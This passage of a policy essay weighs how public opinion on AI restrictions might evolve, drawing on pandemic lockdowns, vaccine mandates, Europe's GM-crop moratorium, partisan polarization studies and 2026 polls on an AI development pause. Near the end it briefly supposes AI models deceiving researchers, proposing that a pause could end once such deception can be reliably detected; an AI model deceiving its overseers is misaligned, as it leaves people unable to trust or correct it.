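Comparisons between AI policy and the pandemic usually liken AI restrictions to lockdowns. But many people also turned against the mRNA vaccines, which companies had developed in under a year, officials had promoted, and some employers had required. They did so even though researchers credit COVID-19 vaccines with saving millions of lives.

The federal government has since cut its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. That August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Kennedy said that such vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, which many specialists disputed. Bhattacharya, by then director of the NIH, said instead that the technology had failed to earn the public's trust. Kennedy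 had helped to lower that trust himself, including in 2021, when he called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made.

AI shares some features with the COVID-19 vaccines. Companies developed it quickly, the president promotes it, and many employers now expect their staff to use it. The newsletter Platformer wrote in 2026 that people's early wonder at chatbots had increasingly turned into anger, anxiety and organised opposition, and noted that The Economist had put a speared robot on its cover with the warning "The AI backlash is only getting started." If people resent AI itself, they may welcome restrictions on it, much as opponents of vaccine mandates welcomed laws banning those mandates.

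The mRNA cuts also suggest that the public may not much mind losing a technology that does not exist yet. Scientists protested, but the pandemic had not started, so nobody fell ill in August 2025 for lack of a vaccine against it. Voters might miss an unbuilt AI model just as little. But if bird flu begins to spread between people, the cancelled work could have saved a great many lives.

Still, AI differs from the vaccines in that most people choose to use it and can see what they get from it. Many people had to be vaccinated to keep their jobs, and a healthy 25-year-old could reasonably doubt that the injection had done them much good. Some polling has even found that frequent AI users worry about it more than other people do, so people who express worry or dislike in surveys may still be quite unwilling to give AI up.

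Anger at AI would also not necessarily produce rules that make it safer. Someone angry about a noisy data centre, or about a chatbot that encouraged a child's worst thoughts, may not care much whether a company privately trains a more dangerous model. The mRNA cuts are an example of a misdirected backlash. Many people were angry about COVID-19 mandates, and the government cancelled research that might help in the next pandemic.

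### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Europe's resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops shows that precaution against a new technology can last for decades. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had hardly heard of genetic modification. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people through beef, and the first GM crops arrived in European ports later that year. The disease gave people a reason to doubt official assurances about food, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. This resistance supports the view that the public is powerful and unpredictable better than the American lockdowns do.

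Several countries then banned GM crops that the European Union (EU) had approved, and large supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter. No law imposed a moratorium, but the EU approved no new GM crop between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. European farming hardly changed after the ruling. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

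Europeans readily tolerated restrictions on GM crops because they gave up so little. The early crops were useful to farmers and seed companies, but they made food at best slightly cheaper for shoppers. Europe also kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which spared meat eaters most of the cost of the policy. An AI pause would leave existing tools in place, so it might be nearly as painless at first. But many people already benefit directly from AI, as they never did from GM maize, and they would notice if users in other countries had much better tools.

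Foreign competition also limits how much protection a pause can give. GM maize in an Iowa field posed no danger to anyone in France, so France could refuse to grow it and ignore what Americans did. But a dangerous AI system could harm people in countries that had paused as well as in the one that built it. A country that paused alone would bear the burden of the pause and get little of the protection, which would give opponents a strong argument for ending it.

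The GM case is also relevant to the dispute between Grace and wolajacy about restarting. The resistance was not permanent, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules for many crops made with newer gene-editing methods. But that took more than 25 years, and older kinds of GM crop stayed under strict rules. Scientific reviews had found the approved crops no riskier to eat than conventional ones, but this evidence was not enough to end the restrictions quickly.

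Europe's precaution had another advantage that an American AI pause would lack. A new crop needed official approval before anyone could plant it, so its opponents could block it by withholding their votes. American AI companies don't need permission to train a new model, so their opponents have to get a law through Congress. The approval rules in the Sanders–Casar bill would move AI closer to the European system. Passing such a law would be hard, but once it was in force, a government could keep a system off the market by not approving it.

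## The case that party leaders and timing decide

Australia's lockdowns burdened people heavily but mostly kept broad support at the time, and even a minor restriction can split people by party. Some people who work on AI policy conclude that an issue divides the public when the leaders of one party adopt it and the leaders of the other react against it, so neither the burden of AI restrictions nor the memory of Covid will determine how Americans react.

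The pandemic gives some support to the view that party leaders and timing decide how much precaution the public will tolerate. American opinion split by party in March 2020, before the restrictions had caused most people much hardship, while Canadian opinion did not. Critics of pandemic rules, such as Bauer and DeSantis, also disagree with each other about AI.

### What divided state legislators over AI

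AI was not yet a partisan issue when American states began to regulate it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines what could make it one, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states from late 2021 and early 2022 and the debates over AI laws in three states. It looks for four "partisan triggers" that might make legislators fall back on party positions: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

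| State and year | Subject | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Public access to the software's records, with no exception for trade secrets | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | AI in hiring | 2019: notice and consent before AI reviews interview videos; 2021: some employers report applicants' race | Support from both parties in 2019; a small group of Republicans against in 2021 |
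| Colorado, 2021 | AI in insurance pricing | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

Legislators agreed most when the problem was new or vague. In the survey, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Agreement was harder once a debate turned to race. Supporters of the Idaho bill first warned that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the software was free of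 bias, and the rest of the bill passed unanimously. The Colorado insurance debate stayed focused on discrimination, and legislators reached no such agreement.

The parties also wanted different tools. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation of AI, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Both parties could accept a duty to inform people, as in Illinois in 2019. Two years later, some Republicans thought even reporting data on race would burden small businesses too much, though the proposal had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans may have accepted them to avoid stronger ones.

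Republican legislators gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but both parties were willing to hear academics on specific questions. At the hearings on the Colorado insurance bill, 10 insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified on one side and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other, with no academics testifying. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Companies can also support regulation. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the risk software threatened, helped draft the Idaho bill.

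The policy area mattered because legislators applied their existing disagreements about it to AI. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it look less like another dispute about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates place a new question in whichever policy area gives it the best chance.

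This evidence is thin. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and the case studies leave out failed bills, including any blocked by party conflict. The facial recognition bill had friendly academics, a divided police lobby and a link to schools, so nobody can tell which of these won over Republicans. All of this also happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI developers had barely begun to lobby the states at the time.

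The study only partly supports the claim about party leaders, because it hardly covers national leaders. Legislators split over race and the size of government, which had divided the parties for decades, without needing direction from leaders. The findings give reasons to expect both partisan division and some Republican support for a development pause. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a new department, and Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of expanding the government's AI expertise. But losing control of AI is a new problem that isn't associated with either party, and the Colorado law shows that a pause, at least on government purchases, can win Republican votes.

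### Biden's executive order

People who think party leaders decide usually point to what happened to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that *Neuron Makers* places just above the most powerful models of the time. The order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body that worked out how to test models for danger.

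AI safety advocates had taken technical proposals to the administration that happened to be in power. On this account, Republicans had been fairly neutral on AI safety, and Biden adopting some of the proposals was enough to turn them against it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That June, the administration removed "safety" from the Institute's name.

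The sequence fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the theory's supporters think. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from climate to immigration, so he need not have been especially hostile to AI safety to revoke this one. Republican legislators also already supported formal regulation of AI much less than Democrats did in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, almost two years before Biden signed the AI order.

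Trump's later policy is a better test. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 his administration was considering a return to something like Biden's approach, and that more than 60 of his allies had urged him to require testing and approval of AI models before release. He postponed one order and signed a weaker one in early June. The signed order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the short testing period and kept it voluntary.

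The White House was careful to distinguish the order from Biden's "top-down" approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Still, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "notable turn" from the administration's earlier policy. Polls in May had shown strong Republican support for such a framework, according to News Times (2026). Biden's name may have made government testing harder for Republicans to accept, but any such effect lasted less than 18 months. Republicans may also have accepted testing only because it was no longer binding.

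### Republicans who back AI rules

Several Republicans in Congress want rules that would bind companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists bills that members of both parties were promoting in September 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a federal programme to assess AI systems. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and a Democratic colleague had proposed that companies build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader bill, whose June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years.

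Within days of Trump's "HOAX" post, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). This should not have happened if party leaders simply decided the matter.

Politicians who take a risk seriously may still not vote for a law. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the November election. In the Senate, talks between Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November, top Democrats demanded new restrictions after reports of safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). If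 Democrats now make AI safety their own cause, the theory predicts that Republicans will move away from it.

Suppose Democratic leaders campaign for AI restrictions up to the 2028 election and Trump keeps calling the danger a hoax. If Republican voters still want restrictions about as much as they do now, the prediction is wrong and party leaders matter much less than the theory claims. It would also count against the theory if the parties' voters split over AI while their leaders agreed.

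### Whether to keep AI safety out of party politics

Many advocates of AI safety have drawn practical lessons from Biden's order. They look for sponsors in both parties before endorsing a bill, use some messengers whom conservatives trust and others whom liberals trust, and avoid close ties to partisan groups. Their worst fear is that opposition to AI safety will become part of one party's identity, as opposition to gun control did, and that this party will repeal whatever it can whenever it wins. By this reasoning, executive orders are especially risky, because one president can sign an order without any votes from the other party and the next can revoke it the same way.

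Some experimental evidence supports this caution. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicizing AI makes it harder to mobilize people. But the experiment was about jobs and automation, and people may react differently to warnings of a catastrophe.

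*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post by garrison (2026), argues that the advice is mistaken when an issue is already popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his federal crackdown in Minneapolis despite intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record licence plates, many right-wing users insulted him but agreed with him in the same comment. By this reasoning, a popular cause improves the image of politicians who adopt it, and their party affiliation doesn't harm the cause. The post also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, so the dispute is mainly about whether to turn partisan allies away. But both retreats came after people had seen the harm, and a president can drop an unpopular policy much more easily than Congress can pass a new restriction.

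Major laws have passed with only one party's support. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of people, passed in its final form without a Republican vote. Republicans tried for years to repeal it and in 2017 failed by one vote in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also passed with only Democratic votes, but three years later Republicans ended many of its tax credits for clean energy. A one-party law seems to last longest when repealing it would take a personal benefit away from many voters. A pause on AI development would give voters no such benefit, so a pause that one party imposed would probably be easy to repeal.

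It would also be hard to pass, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and no party has held that many seats since early 2010. Advocates who want a lasting pause therefore have little choice but to seek Republican support. Those who mainly want to block something, such as preemption of state laws, can work with allies from either party.

### Light rules early or harsh rules later

The argument about timing is that AI companies should accept modest rules while few voters are paying attention. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once AI becomes a leading political issue, policy will depend less on its merits than on how people feel about the economy and big business. Companies that block every compromise push moderate advocates of regulation into alliances with populists, who care less about what happens to the industry. They gain "a few months of being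 unregulated" and then face much worse rules.

Leicht's example is the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. He considers it badly designed, and thinks their wing of the party would eventually have turned against AI anyway, because opposing AI fits its wider case against corporations. He thinks safety advocates should have worked out better proposals in advance for politicians like them to use. He admits that keeping such questions quiet delays the public's say, but thinks elected representatives should have a chance to work on them first. That chance may have ended when Coxon's warning drew wide public attention to AI.

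Some opponents of regulation make the opposite prediction. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) think lawmakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by waiting too long, because good rules come from experience. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner warns that if the Trump administration gives up its light approach now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, feared that the voluntary testing in Trump's June order could be a first step towards licensing. Both sides want to avoid harsh rules but disagree about whether mild rules prevent them or lead to them.

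The pandemic, which Leicht does not cite, supports acting early more clearly than it supports acting lightly. South Korea had strengthened its disease laws after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus. It tested and traced contacts from the start and never ordered its whole population to stay at home. New Zealand also acted early, but with one of the world's strictest lockdowns, and then had few domestic restrictions for most of the following year. The British government advised people on 16 March 2020 to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. Britain's mild measures did not prevent harsh ones, perhaps because they came too late.

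Others have used the pandemic to question whether an AI disaster would bring harsh rules at all. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* disputes an argument, popular with the writer David Chapman and others, that governments would do little about an AI disaster because they went back to neglecting pandemics even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. Nuclear power is a better precedent for the post's view, since the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but led to much stricter regulation. An AI disaster might also be traceable to a company that could be punished, whereas a virus has no owner.

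How governments respond to a crisis depends partly on what they have prepared. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because regulators and legal frameworks already existed. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, even if they are unsure which rules they will need, because building it takes a long time. Trained inspectors and a legal duty to report accidents would place almost no burden on the public, and they might let a government shut down one dangerous system instead of halting the whole industry.

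The attack on Hugging Face was a first, weak test because it did little damage. Congress had set no safety rules for advanced AI before the attack and had still passed none, harsh or light, by early December. A more serious accident would be a fairer test. If governments that already required safety testing and incident reports then cracked down as hard as those that had required nothing, the political case for early, light rules would be wrong, even if the rules had made AI safer.

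## What turned people against pandemic measures

Party leaders explain only part of the resentment. Germans were less divided by party over the pandemic than Americans were, yet many disliked being ordered to do things they would have done willingly if the government had asked. Researchers, mostly in Europe, have studied whether features of the measures themselves put people off, including compulsion, how long the restrictions lasted, how burdensome they felt, and what a lockdown led people to believe about the danger.

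### Compulsion

Reactance is the urge to resist a demand because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. A child shows reactance when she is about to tidy her room but stops because a parent tells her to do it. If adults react the same way, an order can make them less willing to do something they already meant to do.

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in late April and early May 2020. The survey asked how far they would agree to take five measures themselves: using a contact-tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask. People rated each measure twice, once supposing the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and once supposing the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

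Compulsion reduced support most for the app. The share who fully agreed to use it fell from 36% to 18%, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. Compulsion also lowered average agreement to vaccination and to limits on contacts. It made almost no difference on average for travel and masks, because it encouraged about as many people as it put off. Roughly half of the participants gave the same answer either way. Under compulsion, 29% were less willing for at least three of the five measures, but only 7% were less willing for all five.

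An order can make some people more willing to wear a mask. A mask mainly protects others, so someone may be happy to wear one only if everyone else has to. Schmelz thought compulsion made most sense for behaviour that others can see and that people must keep up every day, such as wearing masks, because such cooperation tends to break down when some people get away with ignoring the rule. She recommended leaving the app and vaccination voluntary.

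People who distrusted the government objected more to compulsion. So did people who trusted their fellow citizens, perhaps because they expected others to behave well without being ordered to. People who grew up in East Germany objected less, three decades after the communist state ended.

The survey recorded how people felt about a measure, not whether they would obey it. The answers about voluntary measures were at least realistic. When Germany released its app that June, downloads in the first six weeks equaled about 37% of the phones that could run it, almost exactly the share of people who had fully agreed to use it. The answers about a compulsory app could not be checked this way because Germany never made the app compulsory.

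Opinions also changed over time, though less so on compulsion. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, questioned the same 2,018 Germans in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021. In all three surveys, only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of those who opposed a mandate every time were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Some participants probably answered carelessly, making opinions look less stable than they were. But Schmelz and Bowles calculate that even if nobody had really changed their mind, the true figures would be about 6% and 30%, so the gap would remain.

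A mandate would have done more harm early on, when many unvaccinated people were still willing to get vaccinated. By May 2021, it would have turned only slightly more of the undecided against vaccination than it won over. Schmelz and Bowles also found that age, education and similar characteristics barely helped identify the lasting opponents of a mandate. Beliefs helped much more, including distrust of public institutions, doubts that the vaccine worked and the view that a mandate restricts freedom. The last of these is close to opposition to the mandate itself, so it explains little.

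Reactance also occurs outside epidemics. For *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 3,306 Germans about climate measures. They found strong objections to enforced limits on how people live, even among those who would have adopted a greener lifestyle voluntarily. Mother Jones (2026) cites bans on driving in city centres as an example of such limits. It also quotes Bowles as accepting that mandates can "get you over a hump", though with drawbacks.

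### What vaccine mandates achieved

Many people who resent an order still obey it. In the summer of 2021, Canada's provinces, France, Italy and Germany announced that people would need proof of vaccination, or under some of the rules a recent negative test, to enter places such as restaurants and stadiums. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared the first five Canadian provinces to announce a rule with the five that had not yet announced one. They estimated that an announcement raised the number of people getting a first dose each week by 66%.

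The researchers estimated that by the end of October, the rules had raised the vaccinated share of the eligible population by 2.4 to 3 percentage points in Canada, 4.7 in Germany, 8 in France and 12.1 in Italy. The European figures are less certain because those rules applied to whole countries, so the researchers could only compare each country with its own earlier trend. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of such research, describes another study that also found large gains, but with France ahead of Italy, at 13 points to 10.7. The review also found that passes affected vaccination more consistently than they affected people's stated intention to get vaccinated. Still, Spain reached one of Europe's highest vaccination rates without a national pass.

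American mandates had mixed results. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that state mandates raised the share of health care workers who were vaccinated by about 3 to 6 percentage points, almost entirely in the first four weeks. Pharmacy Times reported that a study of indoor mandates in nine American cities found no consistent rise in first doses. By then, most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one. Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* points out that people could also easily avoid city rules by eating in the next town. New York City fired 1,430 of its own workers for refusing to comply with its vaccine mandate.

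Mandates may have used up goodwill that health officials needed later. Rains and Richards (2024) compared US states that required vaccination for some groups, such as state employees, with states that had banned such requirements. They found that the mandates did not significantly change COVID-19 vaccination, and that states with mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines, which were voluntary, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*.

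The second finding depends on a doubtful statistical choice, because Rains and Richards adjusted for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. If two states both reached 70%, one with a mandate and one without, residents of the state without a mandate were probably keener on vaccines to begin with and would have had more flu shots anyway. The adjustment can therefore make a harmless mandate look harmful. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, ran the same analysis without it, and the result reversed, with mandate states having higher uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines for both adults and children. Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates caused the higher uptake, because the two groups of states differed in many other ways, and these data cannot show whether mandates did lasting damage.

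*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that governors' executive orders banning proof-of-vaccine requirements increased COVID-19 vaccination. Reactance could explain this, since people who no longer felt pushed had less to resist. Another possible explanation is that some people got vaccinated because they trusted a governor who took their side.

The form of compulsion probably also mattered. A French adult who refused the vaccine in August 2021 could take a test or stay out of restaurants. Austria's general mandate offered no such alternatives, and the government withdrew it after society had become more polarized over it, according to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*.

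### Duration and missed end dates

Pandemic fatigue is the feeling of no longer being able to keep up with the restrictions. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 49,116 survey responses from eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. Fatigue rose over time and as the rules became stricter, but fell when more people were dying. People who felt it were more likely to support protests and believe in conspiracies.

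The researchers surveyed some people more than once to check whether a person's discontent grew along with their fatigue. In Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*, Jørgensen calls fatigue a "direct cause" of discontent, which is a little too strong. Following the same person rules out differences that never change, such as upbringing. But someone who lost a job between two surveys might have become both more tired of the rules and angrier with the government.

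The anger was mostly directed at governments. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that as the pandemic weighed more heavily on people in four Western democracies, they became less satisfied with their political system and more open to populist ideas and misinformation, but not less supportive of one another. Bartusevičius, Bor and colleagues (2021) found in *The psychological burden of the COVID-19 pandemic is associated with anti-systemic attitudes* that people who felt a heavier burden were also more inclined towards political violence, although few people were inclined towards it.

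Time alone cannot explain fatigue, because fatigue can fall. In Denmark and Germany it rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and had fallen by that September, according to *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*. By then most adults in both countries had received a vaccine and many restrictions had ended. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the project behind the eight-country study, suggests that governments should tighten and loosen restrictions as the danger changes. But people who think the rules are over may react badly when restrictions return.

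In *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) surveyed Italians about how they would respond if the government extended the lockdown by various lengths of time. People were more likely to say they would comply less if the extension was longer than they had expected. An extension shorter than expected had a weaker effect. The extensions in the surveys were hypothetical, but the answers fit what happened in Italy, where people came into closer contact with each other after the government announced real extensions.

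### How strict the rules felt

The formal strictness of pandemic rules is a poor guide to how restricted people feel. In *Public Perceptions Of COVID-19 Lockdown Policies In Europe*, Falk, Neumann-Böhme and colleagues asked people in seven countries to rate the strictness of their country's rules from 0 to 100. They collected 21,348 ratings from 12,842 people in three rounds between January and July 2021 and compared them with a University of Oxford index of the rules in force. People tended to rate stricter rules as stricter, but the link was weak.

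In the United Kingdom the index fell by almost 37 points over those months, while people's ratings fell by fewer than 5. The last survey round began on 21 June, the day England had been due to lift most of its remaining restrictions, but the government had postponed this by four weeks. Many people may have compared the rules with the freedom they had expected that week rather than with January's lockdown, which would fit the Italian results. In Italy the index fell by about 6 points and people's ratings by almost 8.

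People who struggled to make ends meet or lived with children thought the rules were stricter than others did. Education made no clear difference. People who trusted the government's information about COVID-19 found the rules less strict, while those who trusted information from social media found them stricter. The rules also felt less strict to people in places where more people were dying and to those who thought they were at greater risk.

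Falk and colleagues asked how strict the rules were, and someone can find a rule very strict and still think it right. Their finding that money mattered therefore does not necessarily contradict the American finding that party predicted support for restrictions better than lost wages did. Trust could have affected people's views of the rules or been affected by them, since people who already hated the rules may have gone looking for social media posts by others who agreed with them.

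### Lockdown as a sign of danger

In Britain, people seem to have judged how dangerous the virus was partly from the lockdown itself. For *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 212 people in the UK in June 2020 and 150 of them again that December. Participants tended to agree, for example, that COVID-19 must be serious because the country does not lock down for other illnesses. Their average agreement with such statements was 3.0 in June and 2.6 in December, on a scale from −5 to +5. The more they agreed, the more they supported the restrictions.

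Support also depended on how great a threat people thought the virus was to the country, but how likely they thought it was to harm them or their families made no clear difference. Participants backed most of the restrictions. However, when the researchers listed side effects one by one, such as worse mental health or deaths from other illnesses, participants tended to judge that the harm to individuals and society outweighed the benefits of lockdown.

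This study is small, its participants leaned to the left, and few people know exactly how they came to believe something. Someone who thought the virus was serious for other reasons might also have agreed with the statement about lockdowns. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight. But the idea is plausible, because in March 2020 hardly anyone could judge a new virus for themselves, and nearly everyone would have noticed an order to close every pub in the country.

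If people judge the danger by the rules, they may think it has passed when the rules end, even if it hasn't, and support for remaining precautions could then fall. *Existential insecurity and deference to authority* also found that people who felt fear and stress approved more of their institutions in periods of greater risk, so approval may fade along with the fear. Foad and colleagues add that no government could soon repeat the shock of the first lockdown, so people may take the next health threat less seriously however bad it is.

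Their own survey can't show whether support falls when rules lift. Support for the original measures was lower in December than in June, but England had only just left its second lockdown and many areas were still under tight restrictions. In the United States, majorities still approved of several measures long after they had ended. Willingness to accept new measures may fade more easily, but it is harder to gauge.

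### Which AI measures share these features

AI measures differ in who must comply and in what the public would notice. The table lists the measures already ranked by cost and adds limits on public use. These limits might bar people from using the strongest models or require them to prove their identity first.

| Measure | Whom it compels | When it would end | What most people would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
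| Voluntary standards | Nobody | Open-ended | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Developers | Permanent | Later releases |
| Licensing | Developers | Permanent | Later releases, perhaps fewer products |
| Limits on data centres | Builders and technology companies | Under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez proposal, once federal safeguards exist | Fewer building sites, perhaps lower share prices |
| Development pause | Leading developers | Under the Sanders–Casar bill, once a new department is running and has written its rules | Existing tools improve more slowly |
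| Ban on superintelligence | Leading developers | Permanent | Nothing at first |
| Limits on public use | Individuals | Depends on the rule | The loss of tools they already use |

A pause on training new models doesn't order the public to do anything. People feel reactance when they lose freedoms they think they have, and they don't yet have the freedom to use a model that hasn't been built. Limits on public use are much closer to a mask mandate or a compulsory app, and monitoring what people type into a chatbot at home would be more intrusive than either. Anyone who wants AI restrictions to last should be most careful with limits on use and monitoring.

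Restrictions on companies can also restrict individuals. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to take its best models off the market, and customers lost access to them. Lockdowns often worked the same way, since an order to close a restaurant also kept diners out. Going by the European results, limits on AI use would probably feel strictest to people with little money or little trust in the government, including those who rely on a free chatbot because they can't afford a tutor or a lawyer.

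For AI companies, compulsion may even help. Developers would have to keep up a pause month after month, as people did with mask-wearing, and a company that kept training while its rivals stopped would gain an advantage. Schmelz's reasoning suggests that companies willing to pause would then want a rule that binds the others. Amodei has asked governments to require every leading developer to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do. Large training runs are also easier to detect than private gatherings, though an inspector might still struggle to tell what a data centre is being used for.

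Pandemic fatigue is a poor guide to how people would react to a pause in AI development, because loneliness was an especially important cause of it and a pause would not keep people from their friends. But people found lockdowns easier to bear when more people were dying, and voters would see no daily death toll to remind them of the reason for an AI pause.

Whether a government acts may also affect how dangerous people think AI is. Foad and colleagues cite research on climate change in which some people took the lack of drastic policy as a sign that the risk was small. Most voters can't inspect an AI model, just as they couldn't inspect the virus, so a legal pause might persuade some of them that the danger is real. Others would take their cue from whichever party opposed it, as Americans did over COVID-19. When the pause ended, many people might assume that AI had become safe, just as the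 government was asking them to support testing and licensing for the stronger models that followed.

### What a stated end could change

The Italian surveys are the closest evidence on whether a clear end condition would make an AI pause easier to accept. Applying them to AI is an inference, because the Italians answered questions about their own behaviour in an epidemic, whereas most voters would only approve or disapprove of an AI pause.

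If the same pattern holds, voters would mind an extension more than a long pause they had expected from the start. Ending a pause early would gain less goodwill than extending it would lose, so a government should announce the longest period it thinks it may need. However, a long pause is harder to pass than a short one.

A pause could instead end when researchers pass a stated test, such as showing that they can reliably detect when a model is deceiving them. This would tie the restriction to its purpose. Schmelz and Bowles expect people to resist a mandate less when they are convinced that the problem is severe and that the measure works, and a test would at least give the government something definite to explain. But nobody can say when researchers would pass it. Voters who had expected the pause to last a year could feel cheated in the third year, even if the test had never changed.

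Congress could combine the two by setting a date on which the pause ends unless both chambers vote to renew it, much as Pennsylvania now does with emergency declarations. Elected politicians would then decide on each extension, so it would not be a broken promise, but opponents would get a regular chance to end the pause too soon. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, officials could prolong the pause by being slow to set up the new department.

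## Whether support for AI restrictions survives a price

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would support a pause in AI development, but few have had to give anything up for one. People may stop supporting a precaution once it burdens them, or once they hear of a milder way to get the same protection. Some polls test this by describing the burden or the alternative.

### Two polls on stopping stronger AI

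On 9 September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

As Common Dreams describes the survey, people who wanted only the pause or only the superintelligence ban had to accept or reject both. The article mentions no downsides that participants had to weigh. A year earlier, a question that definitely named no downsides got almost the same result. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% were against. So about two-thirds of Americans seem to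 support a pause when the question names no downsides.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. It used forced-choice questions, which make people pick between two named policies instead of approving or rejecting one. One option was a ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was mandatory standards, which would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks. A third was no regulation, which would leave only users responsible for illegal acts.

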